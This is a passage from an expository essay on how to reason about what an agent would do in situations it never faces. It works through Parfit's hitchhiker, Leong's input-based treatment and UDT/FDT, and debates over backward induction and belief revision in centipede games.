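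CDT drops the assumption that the forecast is accurate. When an agent who follows CDT is in town and considers refusing to pay, he supposes that he refuses and that the driver still forecast that he would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to such suppositions as "impossible interventions".

Schwarz would rather have the agent make a supposition about its own character. *On Functional Decision Theory* asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have an agent suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This supposition involves no contradiction, because some possible agents do choose A. A hitchhiker deciding whether to pay can suppose that he is the kind who pays and infer that the driver would take him. But the driver wants to know about a man whose character is already fixed, and if he is a non-payer, she learns nothing about him by supposing that he has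 a different character.

### Giving the driver a small chance of error

The simplest repair is to make the driver slightly fallible. In Leong's version there is a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the hitchhiker to town whatever he is like, and otherwise she forecasts perfectly. A hitchhiker who never pays then has an expected loss of

9,999/10,000 × 1,000,000 + 1/10,000 × 0 = 999,900,

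while one who always pays loses 50 whatever the number is. If the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1. The non-payer would then have been in town, with no contradiction, because nothing about him made the number 120.

Making the driver fallible also solves a problem for followers of EDT. To evaluate refusing to pay once in town, they need their expected utility conditional on being in town and refusing, which is undefined if that combination has probability zero. Arbital describes the same difficulty in the transparent Newcomb problem as "conditioning on a visible impossibility", and regards it as a distraction. With a fallible driver, the expected utility is defined, and they prefer refusing, which gives 0, to paying, which gives −50. The driver therefore nearly always predicts that they will refuse and leaves them in the desert.

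The error rate hardly affects which policy is best. If the driver picks up non-payers by mistake with probability *ε*, never paying has an expected loss of (1 − *ε*) × 1,000,000, which is more than 50 unless *ε* is above 0.99995. If she also leaves one payer in 10,000 behind by mistake, a payer's expected loss rises only to about 150.

Leong objects that agents may reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from one who errs very rarely. With a fallible driver, a hitchhiker in town can think that he is her one mistake in 10,000 and keep his 50, but he cannot consistently think so if he is certain that she is perfect. Suppose a hitchhiker would pay a perfect driver but refuse to pay a fallible one, however small her error rate. If a perfect driver predicted his choice by imagining herself slightly fallible, she would leave him behind even though he would have paid.

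A hitchhiker might have the opposite habit and pay fallible drivers but refuse to pay perfect ones. If the driver used the same method, she would take him to town and get nothing, so she would not be perfect after all. A smaller error rate doesn't help, because his behaviour changes only when the rate reaches zero. The same worry applies to the "trembling hand" in game theory, which gives every player a small chance of making a mistake.

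Someone might answer that real drivers never predict perfectly, so we lose nothing by assuming that they err. Problems of this kind certainly don't require perfect prediction. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. A hitchhiker also couldn't learn from experience that a driver was perfect, since a driver who is right 99.31% of the time has an even chance of getting 100 forecasts in a row right.

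A hitchhiker can believe that a driver predicts perfectly even if she doesn't, and he acts on what he believes. The driver therefore needs to know how a man with that belief would behave in town, and she will predict wrongly if she assumes that he shares her own view of her accuracy.

### Asking only whether he could be in town

Leong also considers a driver who asks only whether it is logically coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town. If it is, she can count on being paid, because she takes only people who will pay. If it isn't, she drives on. This test sorts the two hitchhikers correctly, since only the one who would pay can coherently be in town.

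For Leong, the difficulty is explaining concretely what makes someone unable to be in town. A commitment not to pay seems empty if it applies only to a situation that cannot arise. A commitment to make the situation impossible seems no better, because anyone in a situation can apparently infer that it is possible.

A commenter on the post disputes this inference. We can reason about an impossible situation with people in it, and those people may be unable to tell that it is impossible. Sometimes their own decisions determine whether it is possible, and if they understand this, they can try to make it possible or impossible.

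This reply gives the commitment a meaning, but it doesn't make the test useful to the driver. To find that a hitchhiker could not coherently be in town, she must already know that he would refuse to pay there. That is easy if the problem describes him as someone who never pays. With an ordinary hitchhiker, she would first have to work out whether he would pay, which is the question she started with.

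The test also gives too little information for some purposes. Suppose the driver demands 50 but leaves a bottle of water for anyone who would have paid at least 20. One hitchhiker would have paid 20 and another nothing. Neither can coherently be in town. A contradictory situation implies every statement, so the test gives the same result for both men, and the driver can't use it to decide which of them should get the water.

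### Asking how he would respond to an input

A hitchhiker can receive the information that he is in town and that his driver is perfect, whether or not it is true. Leong's own solution relies on this difference between a *situation*, which is a way for the world to be, and an *input*, which is what the agent receives from the world. No possible world contains a non-payer whom a perfect driver has taken to town. But a non-payer can receive an input that describes such a world, and he must respond to it somehow. Doing nothing counts as a response, as does crashing, which a computer program might do.

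The idea is easier to picture if the agent is a program. *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry that Leong created, suggests imagining a predictor who has the agent's source code and the input the agent will receive. A machine error or a hacker could still spoil the forecast, but the predictor is close enough to perfect for most purposes. She can work out what the program returns for the input "you are in town" without taking the agent to town.

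Leong's formal construction begins with *world models with holes*, which are collections of facts about the world that leave out how the hitchhiker decides. The problem has three, one for the start and one for each ending. Each model has a matching sequence of observations, which includes the time, the place and the whole problem statement, as though an oracle had told the hitchhiker the rules.

A fixed function *f* then maps each sequence of observations to a number that labels a world model. A second function, *m*, maps each label to its model.

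| Observations, besides the problem statement | Label | World model | Who can be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the desert when the driver arrives | 1 | Forecast not yet specified, no loss so far | Everyone |
| In the desert, then in town | 2 | The driver forecasts payment; his act is open | Those who pay |
| In the desert, then still in the desert | 3 | The driver forecasts refusal; he loses 1,000,000 | Those who don't pay |

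The hitchhiker's decision algorithm, *d*, takes a label and returns an act. Leong uses labels because the observations in the second row give no coherent world model for a non-payer, so an algorithm that took the model itself as input would be given a contradiction. The row's label, the number 2, involves no contradiction, so an algorithm can respond to it whether or not the agent could ever be in town.

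We can now define what an agent would do in a situation that it rules out. Suppose some agents could receive a sequence of observations *o*, but an agent with algorithm *d*₁ could not. By definition, this agent would do *d*₁(*f*(*o*)) in the world *m*(*f*(*o*)). In other words, we take the observations of someone who could be in town and give them to someone who couldn't.

An always-pay algorithm returns "pay" for label 2, so the driver takes the hitchhiker to town and he loses 50. A never-pay algorithm returns "don't pay" for the same label, so she leaves him behind and he loses 1,000,000.

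The driver's forecast and the hitchhiker's act if he gets to town are both *d*(2), so they can never differ. This holds even for hitchhikers who treat perfect and fallible drivers differently. The problem statement is part of the input, so a perfect driver and a driver with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 give different inputs. The driver with the water also gets an answer, as long as the list of acts includes paying 20. One man's algorithm returns that act, and the other's returns "pay nothing".

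In the follow-up post *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong points out that for agents who can be in town, the definition gives the same result as simply asking what they would do there. For agents who can't be in town, the definition explains why, since the driver never takes anyone who would respond to the town input by refusing.

Leong first thought that the method was new, then realised that UDT already uses it. An agent that follows UDT chooses a map from inputs to outputs, and a predictor consults that map. Leong's *f* assigns one world model to each input that represents a consistent situation, and none to other inputs. UDT instead uses a *mathematical intuition function*, which takes an input and assigns probabilities to possible histories of the world.

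### Which input stands for the town?

Leong concedes that a question about inputs is slightly different from the original question about situations. The follow-up discussion also considers keeping the original question but using a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. We could then ask what the non-payer does in a contradictory town. Leong replies that this would also change the question. There are probably several ways of doing it, and some agents may be unable to represent a contradictory situation, whereas every real agent receives inputs.

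The same substitution caused a disagreement about the transparent Newcomb problem. A commenter wrote a short program to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome. Leong didn't dispute that the program worked, but objected that treating it as a version of the problem needed justification. People usually describe the agent as seeing a full box, while the program fits a description in which either the agent or a simulation of it sees one. Leong accepts the second description and only asks that we notice the change.

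The change does not make the driver's forecast wrong if the input she considers is exactly the one the hitchhiker would receive in town, because the same algorithm gives the same act on the same input. If the inputs differ, her forecast may be wrong, and many different inputs may seem to describe being in town.

Suppose the hitchhiker could arrive in daylight or after dark, with equal probability, and pays only in daylight. A construction with one label for the town cannot represent him, because his algorithm would have to return two different acts for the same label. Leong fixes this by describing the world models in more detail, so that each combination of town and light has its own label. Leong warns that such details can affect what we say an agent would do in an impossible situation, even if they don't affect the decision problem as people normally describe it.

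With finer labels, the driver still has to choose a rule. If she knows when they would arrive and considers only that input, she takes the hitchhiker on half of the possible trips, and his expected loss is ½ × 50 + ½ × 1,000,000 = 500,025. If she takes only people who would pay on both inputs, she never takes him and he loses 1,000,000. The arrival time may also be unsettled. She then has to ask when they would have arrived if she had taken him, which is an ordinary counterfactual, and she may be able to give only a probability for each answer.

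The problem is harder if an agent's observation includes everything it remembers, as it does in Demski's *Understanding Trust*. A hitchhiker who pays typically arrives in town remembering that he meant to pay. If we ask what a non-payer would do given the same observations, we are asking what he would do with the payer's memories. A non-payer who always acts on his last resolution might then pay, although he would refuse if he remembered his own plan not to pay.

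The driver could get a better input by starting with what the hitchhiker actually remembers in the desert, including any plan to cheat, and adding only what the journey would have added. Leong's definition allows this, because somebody could arrive in town remembering such a plan, as long as he was going to change his mind and pay. The driver then has to suppose much less, though she still needs some view of what the journey would have been like.

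Even with a well-chosen input, a hitchhiker who knows himself well may notice a contradiction. He has learned that the driver is a perfect predictor, that she takes only people who will pay, and that he is in town, yet he knows that he never pays. Leong comments that this situation is impossible only according to the hitchhiker's model of the world, which could be mistaken.

How he responds may then depend on which belief he drops. If he decides that the driver is fallible, his response only shows how he would treat a fallible driver, and the error-rate repair has the same problem. Treating the problem statement as an oracle's report doesn't prevent this, since he still has to respond somehow to reports that conflict. His response is still definite, so the driver can forecast it, but it may be a poor guide to how he would treat a driver he believed to be infallible.

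The method doesn't apply to some cases. A predictor might put an agent in a certain position only if the agent runs particular source code, regardless of how it would respond to anything. Leong says that UDT isn't designed for such problems. The method also gives limited help with "What if the 1000th digit of π were even?" We can ask without contradiction how an agent would respond to being told that the digit was even, but we learn only the agent's output, not what else would be true if the digit were different.

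### Taking the agent out of the world

Defenders of UDT sometimes answer more briefly that a policy, by definition, specifies an action even for impossible observations. Demski writes a policy as a function π : O → A, from observations to actions. If "in town" is in the set O, the policy assigns an action to it, just as the doubling function has a value for numbers nobody has ever doubled.

A function that nobody calls still has a value, even though, as a sceptic can object, it never returns that value. The driver can sometimes find the value without running the program in an imagined town. If she reads the program and sees that it refuses for every input, she knows that it would refuse in town.

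This is convincing for programs that give an output for every input, but less so for people, whose responses to inputs they never receive may not be settled. The definition also doesn't specify which member of O represents the town, so it doesn't solve the problems about daylight and memory.

Another reply in the discussion of Leong's first post is to remove the agent from the world model before considering any alternatives. We find every place where the hitchhiker's decision appears, which in this problem means the driver's forecast and the hitchhiker's act in town. We cut out both, along with the hitchhiker himself, and put the same candidate decision in each gap. If that decision is "pay", the driver takes him to town and he loses 50; if it is "refuse", she leaves him and he loses 1,000,000. No contradiction arises, because the world model no longer contains a hitchhiker whose decision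 is already fixed. On this approach, a perfect forecast is easier to handle than an imperfect one, since it is just another place where his decision appears.

Leong agrees that this gives the right results, but asks what sort of real hitchhiker corresponds to "refuse" in both gaps. Something about this hitchhiker must explain why he doesn't get a lift. Leong's explanation is that the hitchhiker would respond to the town input by refusing. Nothing he does in town can be the explanation, because he never gets there.

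A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* thinks Leong's approach is easier to describe but harder to apply to unfamiliar cases. The commenter believes people usually treat the desert and the town as separate scenes, which lets us imagine a hitchhiker in town who remembers that the driver expected him to refuse to pay and left him in the desert. This situation is impossible, but we can still find the agent in it and ask what his decision affects.

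Cutting the agent out also requires finding the right gaps, which its proponent admits is difficult. If we count anything that matches the hitchhiker's decision, a piece of paper with "no" written on it counts as an instance of a hitchhiker who says no. To consider saying "yes", he would then have to imagine every "no" in the world changing to "yes", no matter who had said it. Both the driver's forecast and the piece of paper match what he says, but only the forecast belongs among the gaps, so we need another way to tell them apart.

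## What would a player do at a point in a game that play never reaches?

Even without a perfect predictor, ordinary games contain situations that a player's choice rules out. When players take turns, the first player's best move can depend on what the second would do next, and the first may end the game because of what she expects the second to do. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s about what the second player would do at a point that play never reaches. They disagree mainly about what the second player would believe if he did get to move.

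### Reasoning back from the last move

Ann and Bob take turns, and each can either stop the game or pass. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Ann passes and Bob stops | 1 | 6 |
| Both pass, and Ann stops at her second turn | 7 | 5 |
| Both pass, and Ann passes again | 6 | 8 |

This is a short *centipede game*, a type that the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use the same payoffs except that Bob gets 6 in the last row. Here he gets 8, so he is never indifferent between two endings, a condition that several of the results below require.

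*Backward induction* solves the game from the end. At her second turn Ann would stop, because 7 is more than 6. Bob can foresee this, so at his turn he would compare 6 for stopping with 5 for passing, and stop. Ann can foresee that too, so at her first turn she compares 2 for stopping with 1 for passing, and stops. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would have done much better if each had passed once.

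The result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy, or policy for the whole game, is a best reply to the other's from every move onwards, including moves that play never reaches. Bob's strategy is to stop, which keeps Ann from passing, so he never has to carry it out.

The argument depends on Bob, at his turn, expecting Ann to be rational at her next one. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann has passed, and by the same argument a rational Ann does not pass. Pacuit and Roy ask what Bob should think if he does have to move. Either Ann has made a mistake, or she is wrong about how he thinks. It isn't obvious in either case that he should still expect her to stop next time, and if he doesn't, Ann may have no reason to stop at once.

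Rosenthal doubted that sensible people would follow backward induction in such games. Ann needs very little optimism to depart from it, because passing is worth more to her than stopping if she thinks the probability that Bob will pass is above 1/6. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) quotes a similar complaint by Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden about repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Under backward induction, the players defect in every round, however many rounds there are, though each might do better by cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

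Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that players should learn from unexpected moves. If Ann passes once, Bob may expect her to pass again, in which case he should pass too. A rational Ann who foresees this has a good reason to pass.

Cristina Bicchieri's 1988 objection concerns how much the players know about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) works through it for a three-move game. Backward induction succeeds if both players are rational, each knows that the other is rational, and Ann knows that Bob knows she is rational. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at once, so he knows that his turn will never come. If it did come, he would have to give up something he had known.

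So Bob cannot know both that it is his turn and that rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Philip Reny went further in 1992 and argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where play that follows backward induction reaches every decision point.

### Treating the unexpected move as a slip

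In 1975 Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection, proposed imagining players whose hands may tremble, so that they make every available move with at least some tiny probability, whatever they intend. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such errors, as the probability of error shrinks to zero. Nobody errs in the limit, but in the games that approach it, play reaches every point with some probability, so the players need a sensible plan for each one.

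In Selten's model, slips at different moves are independent. Suppose Ann means to stop at both her turns and slips with probability *ε* each time. Once Bob has seen one slip, the probability of another is *ε*²/*ε* = *ε*. Without slips, the ratio would be 0/0, as it was for the hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Bob can expect 5 + 3*ε* from passing, which is less than 6 if *ε* is below 1/3, so he means to stop. Ann can then expect at most 1 + 6*ε* from passing, which is less than 2 if *ε* is below 1/6, so she means to stop at her first turn.

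A different kind of error changes the answer about Bob. Suppose that one Ann in a hundred is generous and always passes, while the rest calculate and never slip. If calculating Anns always stopped at once, only a generous Ann would give Bob a turn, so he should pass. But then a calculating Ann should pass too, and collect 7. If they all passed, Bob's chance of facing a generous Ann would be only 1%, so he should stop.

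In equilibrium, calculating Anns pass about 2% of the time, so a third of the Anns who pass are generous. This makes Bob indifferent between stopping and passing. He passes one time in six, which makes calculating Anns indifferent too. Nearly every Ann still stops at once. But Bob would pass one time in six however rare generous Anns become, whereas with independent slips his probability of passing falls to zero as slips become rarer.

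Independent slips also become hard to believe in if they keep happening. In a centipede game with a hundred moves, Bob might see Ann pass forty times. If she slips 1% of the time, the probability of forty slips in a row is 10⁻⁸⁰, and almost any other explanation is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism of any rule that requires players to expect future rationality whatever has happened so far. Such a rule may be acceptable after one surprise but is much less so after many.

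### Aumann, Stalnaker and what Bob knows

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. In his model, each possible state of the world includes a complete strategy for each player. Each player knows her own strategy but may be unsure of the other's. She is rational at a move unless there is another strategy that she knows would give her a higher payoff from that move onwards. Aumann requires players to be rational in this sense at every move, whether or not play reaches it.

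In the centipede game, a rational Ann would stop at her second turn. Bob knows that she is rational, so he knows she would stop there, and being rational himself, he would stop at his own turn before hers. Ann knows this, so she stops at once. Bicchieri's contradiction does not arise, because Aumann judges Bob's move by what Bob knows in the actual state, where Ann has stopped, so Bob never has to believe that she has passed. Aumann did not claim that real players have, or should have, common knowledge of rationality.

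Stalnaker, whose account of counterfactuals relies on the closest possible world, thought we should judge Bob by what he would believe if his turn came. At a round-table discussion, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker replied with a theorem that it does not. Both took rationality to mean that if a player were to reach a move, she would be rational there. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) showed that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpreted this counterfactual differently.

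Halpern's example has the same order of moves as the centipede game but different payoffs. If Ann stops at her first turn, each player gets 2. If Bob stops, each gets 1, and if Ann stops at her second turn, each gets 0. If nobody stops, each gets 3. Under backward induction, neither player ever stops.

To represent Stalnaker's view, Halpern uses a *selection function*, which takes a state and a move and returns the closest state where play reaches that move. It has to meet three conditions:

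1. Play reaches the move in the selected state.
2. If play reaches the move anyway, the selected state is the actual one.
3. From that move onwards, everyone's strategy is the same as in the actual state.

None of these conditions requires Bob to keep his beliefs about Ann. Suppose that in the actual state Ann stops at her first turn but would pass at her second, that Bob would stop at his, and that both of them know all this. In the closest state where Ann gives Bob a turn, she would still pass at her second, but Bob is no longer sure of it and thinks she might stop and leave him with 0. Stopping gives him 1, and he doesn't know that passing would give him more, so it is rational for him to stop. Ann knows he would stop, so it is rational for her to stop and take 2 instead of 1.

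Both players are therefore rational at every move by Stalnaker's standard, and this is common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that would give them 3 each. By Aumann's standard Bob is not rational, because in the actual state he knows that Ann would pass at her second turn and that passing would therefore bring him 3.

Bob knows how Ann would use a second turn, yet he would doubt it if she gave him a move. These claims are consistent because they concern different suppositions. In the closest state where Ann gets a second turn, Bob has passed and knows what she will do, whereas in the closest state where Bob gets a turn, he has just seen her do something he was certain she would not do.

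Halpern then adds a fourth condition, that a surprise cannot make Bob consider possible any way of playing the rest of the game that he had ruled out before. Bob breaks this condition in the example, because he was sure at the start that Ann would pass at her second turn. With all four conditions, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense again implies backward induction. According to Pacuit and Roy, Aumann's theorem is the special case where Bob's beliefs about the rest of the game do not change at all.

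The fourth condition is a strong assumption about people. It seems right when a chess master knocks over a piece, since nobody would doubt her next move because of it. But if an opponent calmly does what Bob thought impossible, the assumption seems wrong, since Bob then has good reason to wonder what else he has misunderstood.

### What Ann's pass could mean

Halpern's Bob stops because he considers it possible that Ann would stop at her second turn. If he assigns probabilities, a slight doubt is not enough to make him stop. Let *q* be the probability Bob assigns, after Ann has passed once, to her passing again. In the centipede game he can expect 5 + 3*q* from passing and 6 from stopping, and in Halpern's game he can expect 3*q* from passing and 1 from stopping. In both games he should pass if *q* is above 1/3 and stop if it is below. If Ann is rational and knows Bob's rule for revising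 his beliefs, her first move depends on that rule.

| What Bob would conclude if Ann passed | Centipede game | Halpern's game |
|---|---|---|
| She slipped, and will choose well next time | Bob would stop, so Ann stops | Bob would pass, so Ann passes |
| She is rational and has a plan that makes passing worthwhile | Bob would stop, so Ann stops | Bob would pass, so Ann passes |
| She has a 3/4 chance of choosing badly next time | Bob would pass, so Ann passes | Bob would stop, so Ann stops |

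The rule in the middle row is a form of *forward induction*, in which a player looks for a rational explanation of what the other player has done. In the centipede game, passing makes sense for Ann only if she expects Bob to pass too, and she would then stop at her second turn and take 7. Bob should therefore stop. In Halpern's game, Ann gives up a guaranteed 2 by passing, which makes sense only if she is aiming for 3, so Bob should pass.

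Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi developed this idea in 2002. Their players have a *strong belief* in one another's rationality, which they keep until they see something that contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy described it in 2012 as the dominant explanation of why rational players would follow backward induction. However, it establishes less than Aumann's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it supports the course of play that backward induction predicts, but not all of its predictions about moves at points that play never reaches.

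In the centipede game, Ann can pass as in the last row only if rationality is not common knowledge. If it were, Bob would know even after her pass that she would stop at her second turn, so he would stop, and she would have done better to stop at her first turn. Bob's low opinion of her is mistaken here too, since she passes because she has correctly predicted his reaction. In Halpern's game, Ann never passes in the last row, so Bob never forms the mistaken opinion, though he would have if she had passed.

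The slip rule and forward induction agree about both games, but they can conflict. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) discusses a game where player 2 expects player 1 to stay out, and believes she would have played R if she had gone in. She then goes in. If player 2 changes his beliefs as little as possible, he will suppose that she departed from her strategy only by going in, and that she will now play R. But going in and playing R is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy would serve her better whatever player 2 did, while going in and playing L is not. If player 2 looks for a sensible explanation of her move, he will expect L, which changes his own best move.

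The smallest revision keeps as much as possible of what player 2 already believed, while the larger one lets him go on believing that player 1 knows what she is doing. The paper grants that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing. The rules and payoffs of the game don't determine which of these advantages should matter more to player 2.

### Letting the past depend on the choice

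All of these rules assume that when Bob's turn comes, Ann's pass is settled whatever he does. Fourny and colleagues drop this assumption. Their players reason like people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem: "if I were to choose differently, those who moved before me would have foreseen it and acted differently." They believe that earlier moves depend *counterfactually* on their own, not that they can change the past.

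To find the solution, the players eliminate every ending that they could not all foresee and still bring about. In the centipede game this takes three steps:

1. Suppose that everyone foresees that Ann will pass and Bob will stop. Ann would get 1, so she would stop first and take 2. This ending would not happen if the players foresaw it, so they eliminate it.
2. In the endings that remain after a pass, Ann gets 7 or 6. Both are more than 2, so she passes.
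3. Bob can no longer stop, because the players have eliminated that ending. He passes, and Ann stops at her second turn because 7 is more than 6.

Ann gets 7 and Bob gets 5, which is better for both than the 2 and 1 they get under backward induction. Fourny and colleagues call this result a *perfect prediction equilibrium*. They prove that there is exactly one in every finite game without chance moves where players can see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two endings. It is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other ending would be better for one player without being worse for another. But it is not always better for everyone than the backward induction result. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, finds that some games where players move at the same time have no equilibrium of the corresponding kind.

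One of their examples has nearly the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which leaves both with 0, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Backward induction predicts that Peter will refuse. In the perfect prediction equilibrium he trusts Mary and she cooperates, because she reasons that he would never have trusted someone who was going to cheat.

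This theory leaves undefined what a player would do at a move that play never reaches. According to *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), the equilibrium assigns decisions only to the moves that play reaches. Fourny and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the paradox came from assuming rationality at moves that rational players never reach. They still have to suppose that Bob stops in order to show that he won't, but they treat this as an ordinary proof by contradiction, which doesn't commit them to saying what would happen if he did.

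The equilibrium requires Bob to accept 5 when he could stop and take 6. If he follows CDT instead and Ann wrongly takes him for a one-boxer, she passes and gets only 1. So she can rely on the equilibrium only if Bob reasons as the theory describes. Fourny replies that the players don't need to be able to predict one another perfectly, as long as they believe they can. That may explain why two people who share the belief cooperate, but it doesn't give Bob a reason to hold it.

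*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) also proposes a method in which earlier moves can depend on later plans. A player who considers a change compares complete plans, including how her moves are tied to those of others, and recalculates the probability of each course of play. Her plan for a later move can therefore affect the probability that play reaches that move. Backward induction, by contrast, treats each move as the start of a new game.

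### Why the payoffs are not enough

The payoffs alone determine what a rational player would do at the last move of the centipede game. Ann would get 7 by stopping and 6 by continuing, so she would stop regardless of what she believed about Bob. This assumes that she would still be rational at that point, which someone might doubt.

Bob's move is different, because his best choice depends on what he would believe after a surprise. The payoffs, his rationality and his beliefs before the game don't determine this. Aumann's theorem implicitly uses a rule for how Bob would revise his beliefs, because it keeps his beliefs about the rest of the game fixed. Once we state a rule, whether a rational Bob would stop normally has a definite answer, as the table shows. Without one, "a rational player in Bob's position would stop" has no settled truth value, even though Ann's first move may depend on it.

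Bob may have a habit of treating surprises as slips, or as signs of bad judgement. Ann could learn about it by watching him play other games, and could then work out what he would do at a turn she never gives him. But she would be relying on his character as well as his rationality, since a rational player could have any of several such habits.

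## Does an agent's algorithm settle what it would do?

Ann could be more confident about Bob if he were a computer program and she could read his code. The code would specify his response to every position, including those that play never reaches, so she would not have to infer his habits from other games. People who study decision theory with artificial agents in mind often treat every agent as a program of this kind. If they are right, what an agent would do in a situation it never faces is as definite as the answer to a sum.

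### An answer that nobody has computed

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's decision process as the implementation of a fixed mathematical function, which takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. This description leads to a simple argument:

1. An agent implements a function *f* from inputs to actions.
2. A function has exactly one value for each of its inputs.
3. That value is a mathematical fact, which holds whether or not anyone computes it.
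4. So there is a fact about how the agent would respond to every input, including those it never receives.

Even if the coin lands so that Omega never asks the agent for $100, *f* still has a value for that request, either "pay" or "refuse", just as 6288 + 1048 was 7336 before anyone built a calculator.

The argument avoids much of the earlier trouble with counterfactuals, because the value of a function doesn't depend on which possible world is closest. Adams could find nothing in Saul that settled what he would do, since a free man can act out of character, but a program can only return the value of its function. The argument also covers agents that never exist. For these it relies on a function, which is no more mysterious than a number, whereas Suárez had to give merely possible people a property that Adams could make no sense of.

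Agents that choose at random fit too, if we count the random numbers they use as part of the input. A program that pays on seven of ten equally likely digits has a 0.7 chance of paying, and this is also a mathematical fact. Some programs run forever on certain inputs and never return an action. Whether a program does so on a given input is a mathematical fact as well, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every such case, so a predictor may be unable to find the answer even though it exists.

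Few people would dispute the second and third steps. The argument depends mostly on the first, because anyone who writes an agent as a function has already assumed that it has a response to inputs it never receives. We need to know what makes *f* the agent's function, rather than another function with a different value for the $100 request.

### Which function is it?

Suppose an agent has received three requests for money and agreed to each. Two descriptions fit everything it has done.

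| Request | Received? | Generous function: pay any amount | Capped function: pay any amount below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| $20 | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| $50 | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| $100 | No | Pay | Refuse |

Mathematics tells us what each function returns for $100, but it cannot tell us which of them this agent implements.

If we look inside the agent and find that its code compares each request with 100, the capped function is the better description. But inspection may still leave us a choice between descriptions. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error if someone adds 1 to 99,999,999. We can say that it computes addition and fails on large sums, or that it computes a different function whose value for those sums is "error". If nobody ever enters such a sum, both descriptions fit everything the calculator has done. An engineer can predict the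 error from the circuits, but whether that error is the calculator's answer or a failure to answer depends on what we think the calculator is for.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates it. If the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run an agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation of the predictor's symbols and two boxes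 under another.

His example may be less damaging than it looks. A reader on LessWrong suggests that two processes are the same, for the purpose of making a decision, if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. The calculators meet this condition whatever the minus sign means. The reader also imagines an agent written in the programming language C, with a twin written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what the program does, so it can infer the twin's choice from its own without deciding which notation is correct.

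MacAskill's stronger point is that a process usually runs many algorithms. On most accounts of computation, it runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and many such mappings usually exist. If part of the US economy happened to match an agent's algorithm, FDT would have the agent consider how a different choice would change the economy. The reader's test gives a partial answer. Someone would normally have to know the agent's decision already to build a mapping from economic data to that decision, so the economy offers no shortcut to finding it. But the reader admits that the test works only for programs that take enough computation for a shortcut to be noticeable. Shortcuts also come in degrees, whereas FDT requires a definite division between what changes with the agent's output and what stays the same.

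Levinstein and Soares (2020) accept in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of algorithmic similarity. A recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks whether the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, would have a different output if the algorithm of the older Claude Opus 4.6 did. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor uses anything less than an exact copy of the agent.

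In another of the essay's examples, I play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to me until then, and the other person defects. If I defect too, we seem to be running the same algorithm, and according to FDT, people who share an algorithm should cooperate. If I cooperate, we are evidently running different algorithms, and I should have defected. The table of requests helps explain the puzzle, since two agents can have identical histories and still implement functions that differ on the next input. The puzzle could not arise if we were also physically identical and deterministic and received the same input, because we would then have to make the same choice.

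Despite these examples, we can still predict how a particular machine would respond to a request for $100. If it is a well-made digital computer, its construction gives one response a chance close to 1. But this prediction relies on an ordinary counterfactual about a machine, and mathematics helps only once the physical facts have narrowed down which function the machine computes.

### The part that decides

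People are harder to describe as functions than computers are. Some defenders of FDT reply that we only need a function for the part of a person that makes a given decision. For example, a predictor might know that a woman would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that choice depends only on a short piece of reasoning that many other people share. The predictor might still have no idea what she would draw if someone handed her a pencil, because that depends on her mood, her memories and the conversation she has just had.

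This makes it more plausible that there is an answer for people as well, at least those who have made up their minds about Newcomb's problem. If someone is still wavering, her choice depends on her temperament and on whichever argument she heard last, so nearly everything about her belongs to the part that decides.

A predictor can also be accurate without examining that part. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill reports Demski's suggestion that supporters of FDT could accept that recommendation. He replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

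### Trying to condition on an act of probability zero

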